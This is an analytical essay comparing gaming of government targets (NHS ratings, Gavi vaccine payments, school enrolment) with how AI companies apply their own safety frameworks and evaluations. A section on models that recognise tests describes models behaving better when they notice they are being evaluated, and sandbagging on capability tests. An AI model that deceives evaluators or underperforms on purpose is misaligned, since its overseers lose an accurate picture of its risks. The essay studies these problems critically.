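*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the targets that Tony Blair's government set for the English health service with those set for Soviet industry. From 2001 the health department published a star rating for each NHS trust, a local organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. The rating combined about 50 targets, and managers could lose their jobs over a bad one. Bevan and Hood found signs of three kinds of gaming that economists had described in the Soviet Union.

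Ratchet effects occur when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who does very well will face a harder target, and so has a reason to hold back. The economist Alec Nove observed that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Researchers found the same pattern in the NHS in the 1990s, when hospitals had targets for cutting costs.

Threshold effects occur when everyone faces the same fixed target. Those below it try harder, but those above it can let their performance slip, so results cluster around the target. Ambulance trusts that had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes aimed to meet that figure but not exceed it. Critics alleged that some trusts met it by moving ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, so that more patients got an ambulance in time but people in villages waited longer.

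Output distortion means reaching the target at the expense of something that nobody measures. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

A remedy for one kind of gaming can make another worse. If planners replace a uniform line with targets based on each manager's past results, they reduce crowding but strengthen the ratchet, in which good results lead to harder targets. The MDGs avoided the ratchet because their targets stayed fixed until 2015, but a target gave a country that had already met it little reason to keep improving. AI companies that set their own dated safety goals are more exposed to the ratchet, since outsiders will expect more of a company's next goal if it easily beats the current one.

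Some trusts changed their records. Inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The evidence was a spike in the number of calls at eight minutes and a shortage just above it. Normally the number falls fairly smoothly as response times increase.

Patients' reports suggest that waits in emergency departments did become shorter, though by less than the hospitals claimed. According to official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent in spring 2004. In 2004–05, the official share seen within four hours was 96 per cent, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said they had got through that quickly. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier. Bevan and Hood could not establish how much of the overall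 improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

### Twenty dollars a child

From 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that helps poor countries vaccinate children, paid governments $20 for each additional child who received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. It relied on the governments' own figures. Nurses recorded the doses, clinics passed the totals to district offices, and health ministries added them up. Staff at each stage had benchmarks to meet, and few had much reason to question a high number.

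In *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (2008), Lim, Stein and colleagues compared official reports with household surveys in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. Where a country had no survey for a given year, they estimated coverage from its other surveys and other data. In the 51 countries that received payments from Gavi, governments reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 9.2 million, so even the top of the range was a third below the reported figure. Gavi paid out $290 million, about $140 million more than the survey-based estimates would have justified.

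Countries varied widely around the average. Six overstated their increase in coverage about fourfold, ten overstated it more than twofold, 23 overstated it by less than that, and eight reported a smaller increase than the surveys found. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100 per cent, while survey estimates were nearer 50.

A gap like this does not prove fraud, because both sources have errors. Shortly after the study appeared, a commentary from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, explained that surveys tend to come out too low and clinic records too high, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Mothers forget whether a child had all three doses. Health workers may vaccinate the same child twice during a campaign, or tick the box without giving the injection because it is easier. The true figure is probably between the two. A follow-up from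 the same institute, *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), criticized the statistical method as hard to follow and asked why, if officials were greedy, those in eight countries would have claimed too little.

Surveys also disagree. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* reports that, for Pakistan in 2012, one survey put vaccination coverage at 65 per cent and another at 81 per cent. A ministry that reported 80 per cent would look dishonest if judged by the first survey, even though the second nearly matches its figure.

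The percentage of children vaccinated is calculated from two numbers, the children vaccinated and the children in the district, and either can be wrong without anyone lying. A Center for Global Development working group lists several ways this happens. Clinics may count the doses they sent out instead of the doses nurses gave, or leave out private doctors. The number of children in a district may come from an old census, so if families have since moved in, clinics can appear to have vaccinated more children than live there.

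Lim and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by checking whether the gap between reports and surveys changed when Gavi's payments began. Mothers' memories and old censuses may distort the figures, but those distortions don't grow when a donor starts offering money. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes over time, Lim and colleagues found that the payments significantly widened the gap.

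*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) added a better comparison. Gavi's payments depended on the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine but not on the measles vaccine, which the same clinics gave and recorded. If poor record-keeping were the cause, exaggeration should have grown for both. Using 91 surveys from 41 African countries, the paper found that exaggeration grew after 2000 for the vaccine tied to payments but stayed about the same for measles. It's hard to think of an innocent explanation that would affect only the first vaccine and begin only when the payments did.

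The institute's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* estimates that the payments led African governments to overstate coverage by about 5 per cent, which sounds much less damaging than the 2008 estimate. But Gavi paid for increases in coverage, and a small error in the level becomes a large error in the increase. If coverage rises from 60 to 65 per cent and the ministry overstates the second figure by 5 per cent, it will report about 68 per cent. It will then claim a gain of eight points instead of five, and the donor will pay 60 per cent too much.

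Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments* (2008) reported within a week of the study's publication that Gavi had frozen the payments, and the scheme later ended. Official figures did not become more reliable without the reward. In 1999 the World Health Organization and UNICEF adjusted poor countries' vaccination figures by less than one percentage point on average, but by 2017 they were cutting them by six points, according to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*. The agencies may have made larger cuts because they had become stricter, or because ministries had other reasons to please donors.

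As in the English emergency departments, real improvement may well have accompanied the inflated reports. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used only survey data for one of its estimates, to avoid inflated reports, and found that coverage with this vaccine rose by about eight percentage points in countries eligible for Gavi's funding. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of two to 14 points, and a comparison of countries close to Gavi's income limit found almost no effect.

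### Head teachers and pupil grants

In the vaccination scheme, governments gave donors inflated figures. In schools, head teachers gave them to governments.

When African governments abolished fees for primary school, many replaced the lost income with a grant for each pupil. A school that reported more pupils now got more money, and often more teachers. Parents who answered household surveys had nothing to gain from exaggerating. Sandefur and Glassman used 46 surveys from 21 countries. Where a country had at least two suitable surveys, they compared the change in enrolment between them with the change in the education ministry's figures. The table shows this comparison, in percentage points, for five countries that had all abolished fees by the end of the period.

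| Country | Period | Fees ended | Change in ministry figures | Change in surveys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1998–2003 | 2003 | +17.8 | −3.6 | 21.4 |
| Rwanda | 2005–2010 | 2003 | +16.9 | +1.9 | 15.0 |
| Ethiopia | 2000–2005 | 2002 | +21.6 | +12.0 | 9.6 |
| Tanzania | 1999–2004 | 2001 | +36.9 | +38.1 | −1.2 |
| Lesotho | 2004–2009 | 2000 | −2.0 | +7.9 | −9.9 |

Official enrolment grew faster than survey enrolment in 15 of the 21 African comparisons, by an average of 3.1 points across all 21. Outside Africa, official enrolment grew slightly more slowly than survey enrolment. The timing again suggests a financial incentive. Official growth exceeded survey growth by 2.4 points before governments abolished fees, and the gap was about ten points larger afterwards. The ten-point estimate comes from 21 comparisons in 14 countries, so it could easily be several points too high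 or too low.

A sudden jump in reported figures can be real. Tanzania's ministry reported a very large rise after fees ended, and the surveys confirmed it. The ministry's level was about 13 points too high in 2004, but it had been too high by about the same amount before the fees ended.

Kenya is the most striking case in the table, but also an ambiguous one. *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (Center for Global Development, 2013) shows official enrolment jumping in 2003 while two independent series stayed flat, and attributes this to new incentives for head teachers. But the ministry's figure was 26 points below the survey's in 1998 and still slightly below it in 2003. Some of the new pupils may have been in school all along, and head teachers may have begun to register them properly only when registration brought in money. The growth would still be false, but partly because the old figures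 were too low.

Other differences between the sources have nothing to do with money. A child may be registered but seldom attend, or be registered at two schools. Ministries often miss private schools, which makes their figures too low. The size of the gap is therefore not enough for an outsider to tell whether someone has gamed a figure. The best evidence in both studies was when the gap opened and whether it opened only where there was something to gain.

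### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, tied a threshold to an honesty test called MASK, which puts a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise states to be true. Under the risk management framework that xAI (2025) published in August, the company would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on the test. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 about a week later, a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time.

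xAI published the score and gave its reasons. The model was for writing code as an agent, the company did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, and so the result did not raise serious concerns. It added that the model was less capable than Grok 4 at tasks that could be misused. There is something in this, because a false answer to a medical question can do harm that a coding tool is unlikely to do. But as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, the rule contained no exception for particular uses or for weaker models. The framework also used the score to guard against loss of control over a model, and Gallagher argues that this danger is greater with agents, which act on their own.

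An exception for coding tools might have been reasonable if xAI had written it into the framework beforehand. Adding one after the result is closer to what some English hospitals did when they had to find every emergency patient a bed within 12 hours. They put trolleys in the hallways and classified them as beds.

xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49 per cent. After the earlier release, it is tempting to see this as proof that the company had pushed the score just under the line. A single score can't show that. Some honest results will fall just below any limit, and one model gives no distribution in which to look for a spike like the one in the ambulance records.

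Still, a one-point pass like this one means little. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model would lie on 51 per cent of all such questions. By chance alone, it would score below 50 per cent about one time in four. If a developer ran the test five times, with fresh questions each time, the chance of at least one passing score would be nearly 80 per cent. The developer could then publish only that score, without altering any answers. Nothing suggests that xAI did this, but a reader who sees only the published score can't rule it out. A developer that wants people to trust a narrow pass should therefore publish every run.

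Developers can also train a model on questions like those in the test, which may make it more honest in general or only better at MASK. The measles comparison suggests how to tell which. If scores improved on MASK but not on other honesty tests that no release depended on, the developer probably trained the model for the test.

Meeting the limit without gaming it might not achieve much either. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. If so, the limit had the same weakness as the "improved water" indicator.

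### Why a weak test suits a developer

A developer wants its model to score well on a test of how often it lies, much as a health ministry wants good results, but it wants the model to score badly on a test of a dangerous ability.

Under Anthropic's old policy, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. The policy otherwise required a pause or slowdown, which he thought could badly damage the company and would bring the public little benefit. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

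This is good evidence that the pressure existed, even though he was also defending the new policy. His view that the decisions were sound is less reliable. People under pressure seldom notice when they are being unreasonable, because each choice about which test to run, how long to run it and how to read an unclear result is defensible, even if most of the choices favour the same answer. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold for automated research could be an example of this, or it could be an honest difference of opinion about a vague rule.

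It is easier to understate a model's ability than to exaggerate vaccination coverage. Exaggerating coverage requires someone to record a child who was not there, and a survey team may later visit the village to check. Evaluators can understate a model's ability by ending their tests too soon, giving the model too little time or too few tools, or testing a version that refuses dangerous requests and recording each refusal as a failure. The report can be accurate about every test the company ran and still mislead readers about what the model can do.

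A small trial can have the same effect, and it is cheaper than a large one and more likely to give the company a welcome result. If the model really does double novices' success rate, the imaginary trial with 50 novices in each group would still miss the difference about seven times in ten. The company could then truthfully report that it had found no statistically significant increase in success.

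Another shortcut is to rely on tests of an older model. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 the company released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6 per cent on a set of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. When Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, asked about new tests, a Google spokesperson said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further safety tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Puzzle scores are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build weapons, so the new version may have been no more dangerous than the old one. But only a new test could have established that, and outsiders had no published results to examine.

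Outsiders have one advantage in detecting this kind of gaming, because a single convincing demonstration is enough to disprove a company's report that its model cannot do something. A donor who doubts a vaccination rate, by contrast, has to survey thousands of households. But if outsiders also fail to draw out the ability, the model may still have it, because they may not have tried hard enough either.

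Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital, St George's, that twice drew attention to bad results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations itself. They worry that honest organisations like this may learn to game too if they suffer for their candour while others prosper by gaming. An AI company that tests hard, announces that it has reached a threshold and slows down would be in the same position if its competitors tested less and carried on.

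### Models that recognise a test

Some English hospitals knew in advance when the government would measure waiting times in their emergency departments. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, many drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations for that period. The measurement changed how managers and doctors behaved, but not the patients' illnesses. Nearly everything that development statisticians measure, such as the cleanliness of water in a well, is also unaffected by being measured, though officials may lie about it.

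An AI model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers found that advanced models could often distinguish test conversations from ordinary use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked artificial and was probably a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they showed signs of recognising a test, and worse when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition. The effect varied considerably between models and tests. Counting how often models mention a test gives only a minimum estimate of how often they recognise one, because a model may do so without mentioning it.

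The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and fully control their emissions only during it. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone designing it to. Developers train models partly by rewarding good behaviour in artificial situations, and a model may learn to behave well only in situations that look like those. The developer could then honestly report the results of a careful test and still give a false impression of how the model behaves elsewhere.

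Tests of honesty or obedience are the most exposed to gaming, because they measure what a model chooses to do. Tests of ability are safer as long as the model tries its best, but a model could fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. They have produced sandbagging in experiments, usually by telling the model to do badly or giving it a reason to. Sandbagging on a weapons test would make a dangerous model appear to be below the threshold. That result also suits the developer, so staff would have less reason to question it than to question a surprisingly high score.

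Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may play along with a crime that it would refuse to commit in a real situation. Evaluators then have to decide whether bad behaviour in an obviously invented setting counts, and a company can dismiss an unwelcome result by arguing that the model had recognised the scenario as fiction.

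Bevan and Hood propose reducing gaming by making measurement less predictable. Drivers, for example, may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on or what speed will trigger them. This works only if the people being inspected can't tell when they are being measured. For AI models, evaluators can build tests from records of real conversations, vary them often, and compare the results with how the model behaves after release. That is feasible for everyday tasks such as writing code, but much harder for the dangers that capability thresholds cover, because hardly anyone asks a model for help with a pathogen in ordinary use.

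## Which commitments do governments and labs honour, and which do they skip?

A government or company with many commitments can often avoid the effort of gaming its results, and the risk of being caught, by reporting accurately on the convenient commitments and saying little about the rest.

### What governments put in their SDG reviews

Governments report on the SDGs mainly through Voluntary National Reviews, which they present at a UN meeting held each July. UN DESA's handbook for officials (2024) describes the procedure. A government that wants to take part sends a letter to the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council. It then decides who will write the review, whom to consult, how long the text will be and which statistics to put in the annex. DESA encourages governments to cover all 17 goals and lets them go into more depth on their own priorities. The handbook's checklist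 advises officials to consider the review's "storyline".

A country that has presented before gets ten minutes to present again, including any videos, and then takes 15 minutes of questions from other governments and civil society. The UN keeps the review online but doesn't grade it.

Nearly every country has reviewed its progress on the global development goals. In *Democracy and the 2030 Agenda*, Sourek counted 402 reviews between 2016 and 2025, and only Haiti, Iran, Myanmar and the United States had never produced one. According to IISD, another 36 were due in 2026.

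Forestier and Kim (2020), in *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, analysed the reviews of 19 countries to see which goals governments put first. Goal 1, on poverty, and Goal 8, on economic growth and jobs, came far ahead. The pattern held for rich and poor countries alike, according to *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020), a summary by GLOBALGOALS, the research project behind the study. In Bhutan and Vietnam, which Forestier and Kim examined more closely, the favoured goals matched policies the governments had long pursued. This fits the evidence that the SDGs have changed how governments talk more than how they spend.

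Nineteen countries are only about a tenth of the UN's members, and the priorities governments declare may not be their real ones. Forestier's earlier thesis also covered the countries' past policy trends. According to GLOBALGOALS's *Prioritisation of SDGs*, no single goal stood out in those trends, though infrastructure-related goals did somewhat better than the rest. The reviews are therefore better evidence of what governments want to emphasise than of what they do.

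*Implementing the SDGs* (Fukuda-Parr, Volchkova and colleagues, 2023) draws on a much larger sample of 220 reviews from 187 countries, which the UN's Committee for Development Policy studied over five years. Governments most often neglected inequality and the environmental goals, although they gave inequality more attention in later reviews. They also said little about targets for the means of reaching a goal, such as women's access to land.

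Few governments leave a whole goal out of their reviews. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* shows that 44 of that year's 45 reviews covered health. Even the goal covered least often, on the oceans, appeared in 33, and landlocked countries have a good reason to omit it.

Governments' selectivity is easier to see within a single goal or pledge. All but 12 of the 220 reviews mentioned the promise to "leave no one behind". Most governments described welfare programmes for groups such as children, old people and people with disabilities, but said much less about ethnic minorities, indigenous people and migrants. They rarely discussed the laws and economic policies that keep people poor.

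Politically sensitive subjects get similar treatment. Sourek searched the reviews for 12 phrases connected with democracy and found "civil society" in 389 of the 402, but "press freedom" in only 40. These counts exaggerate the gap, because she searched for exact phrases and didn't include "freedom of expression". Fukuda-Parr and colleagues found stronger evidence. Many civil society groups complained in their own reports that governments were restricting them, but only one official review submitted in 2021 mentioned the problem.

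Missing statistics explain only some of the omissions. Rich countries have the best statistical offices, yet their reviews from 2016 to 2020 included a smaller share of the health indicators than middle-income countries' reviews did.

A government can also claim credit for things it would have done anyway. DESA's handbook cites Azerbaijan, which classified 82.3 per cent of its 2022 budget as aligned with its SDGs and targets. With 169 targets to choose from, a finance ministry can match almost any spending to one of them. Azerbaijan's figure may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the SDGs changed what the government spent money on.

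### What rich countries owed to poor ones

Under the MDGs, rich countries never made some of the commitments they would have found awkward. The eighth goal, a "global partnership for development", covered what they should do about aid, trade, debt and medicines, but its targets had no deadlines or numbers. One target was "more generous" aid for countries committed to reducing poverty, with no amount specified.

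The UN had asked rich countries since 1970 to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid. The MDG list included aid as a share of income among its indicators, but set no target for it. In 2014 the main donors together gave about 0.29 per cent. Donors could give less than half of what the UN had asked for without missing an MDG target, whereas a poor country that cut child mortality by half still missed one. The older members of the European Union had separately promised in 2005 to reach 0.7 per cent by 2015, and most of them didn't.

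Similar obligations are among the least reported under the SDGs. In 2020 they included support for the least developed countries and a stronger voice for developing countries in international institutions. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2021 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* adds technology transfer, help building skills and institutions, and fairer trade. Donors have an obvious reason to avoid these subjects, but many of the reporting countries are poor and would be recipients, so they have little of their own to report.

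The United States went further in 2025 when it rejected the SDGs, calling them a form of global governance at odds with American sovereignty. By then it had gone nine years without submitting a review, under presidents of both parties, and had broken no rule because the reviews are voluntary. The rejection at least made its position clear, whereas it is harder to identify a government that keeps endorsing the goals while ignoring most of them.

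### When it makes sense to choose

No government can give 169 targets equal attention. A poor country with a small civil service may do more good by concentrating on a few problems than by starting a programme for each target. Laos, for example, covered all 17 goals in its 2024 review and added an eighteenth, on unexploded bombs, which few other countries need but Laos has good reason to want. It then chose 11 of the 18 for closer analysis.

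In a 2017 survey, researchers from the think tank New America and the OECD asked 85 experts to choose the most important targets (Eevee, 2020, *Prioritizing among the Sustainable Development Goals*). The rule of law came first and extreme poverty second. This supports the governments' emphasis on poverty but not on growth, which wasn't among the experts' top six.

GLOBALGOALS accepts that prioritising poverty reduction and growth may be sensible for each country, but warns that the world could then make too little progress on the other goals. Fish stocks and the climate are obvious examples, because each country bears only a small part of the damage it causes.

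A government defends its priorities most convincingly when it names the goals it is putting off, explains why, and still publishes the figures for them. Forus, a network of civil society organisations, complains that the reviews have no minimum standards and that governments routinely sanitise them. Forus has an interest in a larger role for its members, but requiring every review to include a short list of figures would make it harder for governments to hide their results on the goals they put off, while leaving them free to set priorities.

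### Late, thin and missing frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit in France. Six of the 20 signatories still had none at the end of 2025, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that both publish a full framework.

Neither company appears to have given a detailed public explanation. The index's reviewers describe Z.ai as leaving the matter to Chinese regulation, and criticise Mistral's leaders for playing down the most severe risks. Deferring to a regulator is reasonable if the regulator covers the same dangers, but Z.ai had also promised to publish its own framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, so they have broken no such promise, but people who worry about their models have just as much reason to want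 a framework from them.

xAI met the deadline with a draft that Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late. The delay mattered less than what changed in between. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the draft contained specific capability thresholds that xAI left out of the final version. In July 2025, a month before that version appeared, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks. xAI may have had technical reasons for dropping them, but it removed the numbers at the moment when they would have had an effect.

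Other companies published their frameworks on time but left out much of what makes a framework useful. Signatories agreed in Seoul to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. In the same assessment, all 12 companies with frameworks scored below 25 per cent on how well they defined the risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to recognise a severe risk.

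Cohere, which mainly sells models to businesses, excludes the danger of a model acting or copying itself without human control, because it considers the research on that danger immature. If Cohere's models are well behind the most capable ones, this resembles a landlocked country's decision to skip the goal on oceans. Immature research would be a poor reason for a company at the frontier, where the research is immature partly because the models are so new.

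### Disputes over what a framework required

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating called for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers and users don't want. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

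OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards to apply only when a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning it could work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. This makes some sense, since a model that is good at hacking but loses track of its task after a few minutes is less likely to do damage on its own. But two outside critics, thezvi and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the text unambiguous.

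OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. That weakens its explanation considerably, because a safeguard that applies only once an ability is proven may never apply if the company can't measure that ability well. The dispute seemed to matter more in practice by August, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Google defended relying on old evaluations for the updated Deep Think mode by saying that the mode still ran on Gemini 3 Pro. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on this newer model from the start. If so, customers used a new frontier model for a week while Google referred people to an evaluation of the old one.

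That inference is plausible but doesn't settle whether Google broke its framework. Whether Google must run new evaluations depends on a model's performance, whatever its name, and Google may have met this requirement with the further tests it mentioned but didn't publish. If so, it kept its promise to test, but the public had no way to tell.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic had endorsed the law. Shortly before it took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

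Anthropic presents the compliance framework as its response to the law, and the scaling policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, which may go beyond the law. A company has good reason to separate the two, because if a state can fine it for breaking its own framework, every ambitious sentence in that document creates legal risk and lawyers will want to remove it. But the separation leaves the most detailed promises in the document that is easiest to change. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February was in the voluntary policy.

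### Broken, narrowly read or never made

People often describe all these cases as companies breaking their promises, but they differ in important ways.

| | Governments | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a commitment | EU members that pledged 0.7 per cent in aid by 2015 and gave less | Seoul signatories that published no framework; xAI on its honesty limit |
| Read a commitment narrowly | Treating "leave no one behind" as a matter of welfare payments | OpenAI on GPT-5.3-Codex; probably Google on Deep Think |
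| Never made the commitment | Donors under the MDGs, which set no dated level of aid | Alibaba and DeepSeek on Seoul; Anthropic on binding safeguards in its compliance framework |

Anyone can check whether Mistral published a framework by February 2025. A dispute over a narrow reading is harder to resolve, because it depends on what the text was meant to say, and the company that wrote the text also interprets it. Gallagher points out that there is no independent body to settle such disputes before a model is released. OpenAI's condition about autonomy, like xAI's exception for coding tools, would have been easier to defend if it had clearly been in the framework before the release.

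It makes little sense to accuse a company of bad faith over a commitment it never made. Outsiders can only argue that it should have made one, by pointing to the danger or to competitors that did. If people judged companies only by their broken promises, DeepSeek would look better than a company that made 50 demanding promises and kept 45, and companies would soon learn to promise less.

### Two scorecards

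Scorecards avoid this problem by marking companies down for commitments they never made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, compares what 12 companies wrote in their frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers drew up 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One person first scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results. Each company got between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with a higher mark for "we will" than for "we may consider".

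The overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so a low score doesn't mean that a company does almost nothing. The pattern of gaps is more informative. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Both practices are established elsewhere, so the difficulty of the science can't explain their absence. They would also give someone inside the company the job of objecting to a release.

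The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, takes a broader approach. For its Summer 2026 index, staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, on topics such as testing, harm already done, whistleblower protection and public disclosure. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

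These are the results for the five companies that appear in both.

| Company | SaferAI score for its framework | Index grade for its framework | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Of the four others in the index, Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both lists. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the index had not used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks. The two lists also cover different periods. SaferAI graded the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pause commitment, while the index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for dropping it.

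Meta's ranking relative to Google DeepMind depends on what reviewers measure. SaferAI ranks Meta just ahead because Meta's framework describes specific threats in more detail and relies less on discretionary phrases. When reviewers also consider research and testing, Google DeepMind ranks well ahead.

Both scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. SaferAI looked only at the frameworks, so a careless company with a well-written framework may score better than a careful one that writes little. It also checked whether a framework contains a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model. The index includes some evidence of conduct, such as safety benchmarks and a record of incidents, but the institute can't verify what companies say about themselves and assumes that official reports are truthful.

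Each organisation also has ties to what it grades. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. The institute gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. A company with excellent safety tests could therefore miss some credit because it rejects the statement.

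A company could game SaferAI's score without changing any of its models. The researchers published their reasoning for every mark, along with suggestions for improvement. This is good practice because it shows well-intentioned companies what is missing, but it also gives a company that only wants a better score a list of sentences to add. Such a company could copy the firmest wording from its competitors, replace "may" with "will" and give an existing manager the title of chief risk officer. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues describe governments doing much the same under the SDGs, adopting the outward form of a reform without changing anything in practice.

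The scoring can also discourage candour. A company that isn't sure it can keep a promise ought to write "we may", but it will lose marks if it does. If it writes "we will" to get the marks, it is more likely to break the promise or interpret it narrowly.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the latest index, and the institute credits it with publishing a more detailed framework. The added detail could reflect better safety work or better drafting. The next few system cards should help show which, if they report tests that the new framework added or a release that Meta delayed because of the results.

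## Who checks the reports, and what do they find?

Neither scorecard can show whether a company's account of its own tests is accurate, because outsiders have little more evidence than the company's documents. Donors had the same trouble with health ministries' records, so they paid interviewers to visit households and ask people directly.

The best-known effort of this kind, the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), began in 1984 with money from the American aid agency USAID. The American contractor ICF and its predecessors helped national statistical offices run more than 400 surveys in about 90 countries. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, started its Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys (MICS) in 1995 to track progress towards the goals of the World Summit for Children. The two programmes coordinate their questionnaires, so researchers can usually compare a DHS survey from one country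 with a MICS survey from another.

### How statisticians count child deaths

Officials can calculate child mortality from birth and death records in countries that register nearly every birth and death. In many of the countries with the highest rates, these records are too incomplete, so interviewers ask a sample of women aged 15 to 49 when each of their children was born, whether the child is still alive and, if not, at what age the child died.

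Statisticians work out the risk of death at each age from the children who passed through that age in the previous five years, because most children born in that period haven't yet reached their fifth birthday. Suppose 3 per cent died in their first month, 2 per cent of the survivors died before their first birthday, and 3 per cent of the remainder died before their fifth. The chance of surviving all three periods is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.922, so the under-five mortality rate is 78 per 1,000 births.

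These answers also contain errors. Interviewers can't speak to mothers who have died, and where HIV was common, those mothers' children were more likely to have died too. Parents may leave out a baby who lived only a few hours. Some interviewers have also backdated births to avoid a long set of extra questions about children born in the last few years. Statisticians can detect this from a shortage of births just inside the time limit and a surplus just outside it, much like the bunching at eight minutes in the English ambulance records.

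Successive surveys can therefore disagree. In Nigeria they put child mortality at 120 deaths per 1,000 births in 2016–17, 132 in 2018 and 102 in 2021. The true rate almost certainly did not rise by a tenth and then fall by more than a fifth so quickly. A minister or an opponent who could choose which two surveys to compare could show the trend that suited them.

The UN Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation exists to prevent this. UNICEF leads the group, which also includes the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank and the UN's Population Division. The group collects every national survey, census and register it can find, sets aside those with serious flaws, and corrects for the mothers who died of AIDS. It then fits a curve through the remaining figures, allowing for the kinds of source that tend to be too high or too low. Governments see the draft and can object or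 send missing data. The group publishes the individual figures, the curve and a range of uncertainty, so critics can see which sources raised or lowered the estimate. A university institute in Seattle makes rival estimates from much the same data.

### When a government dislikes the result

A country's own figure and the international one often differ for routine reasons, such as a different survey or an older census. Sometimes the difference becomes a political dispute. In May 2022 WHO estimated that 4.7 million more people than normal had died in India during the first two years of the Covid pandemic, about ten times the official count of Covid deaths. The Indian government rejected the estimate, arguing that WHO should have used India's death registration data instead of a mathematical model. Part of the complaint was fair, because WHO had monthly figures from only some Indian states and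 had to infer the rest. WHO recorded the objection and published its estimate anyway.

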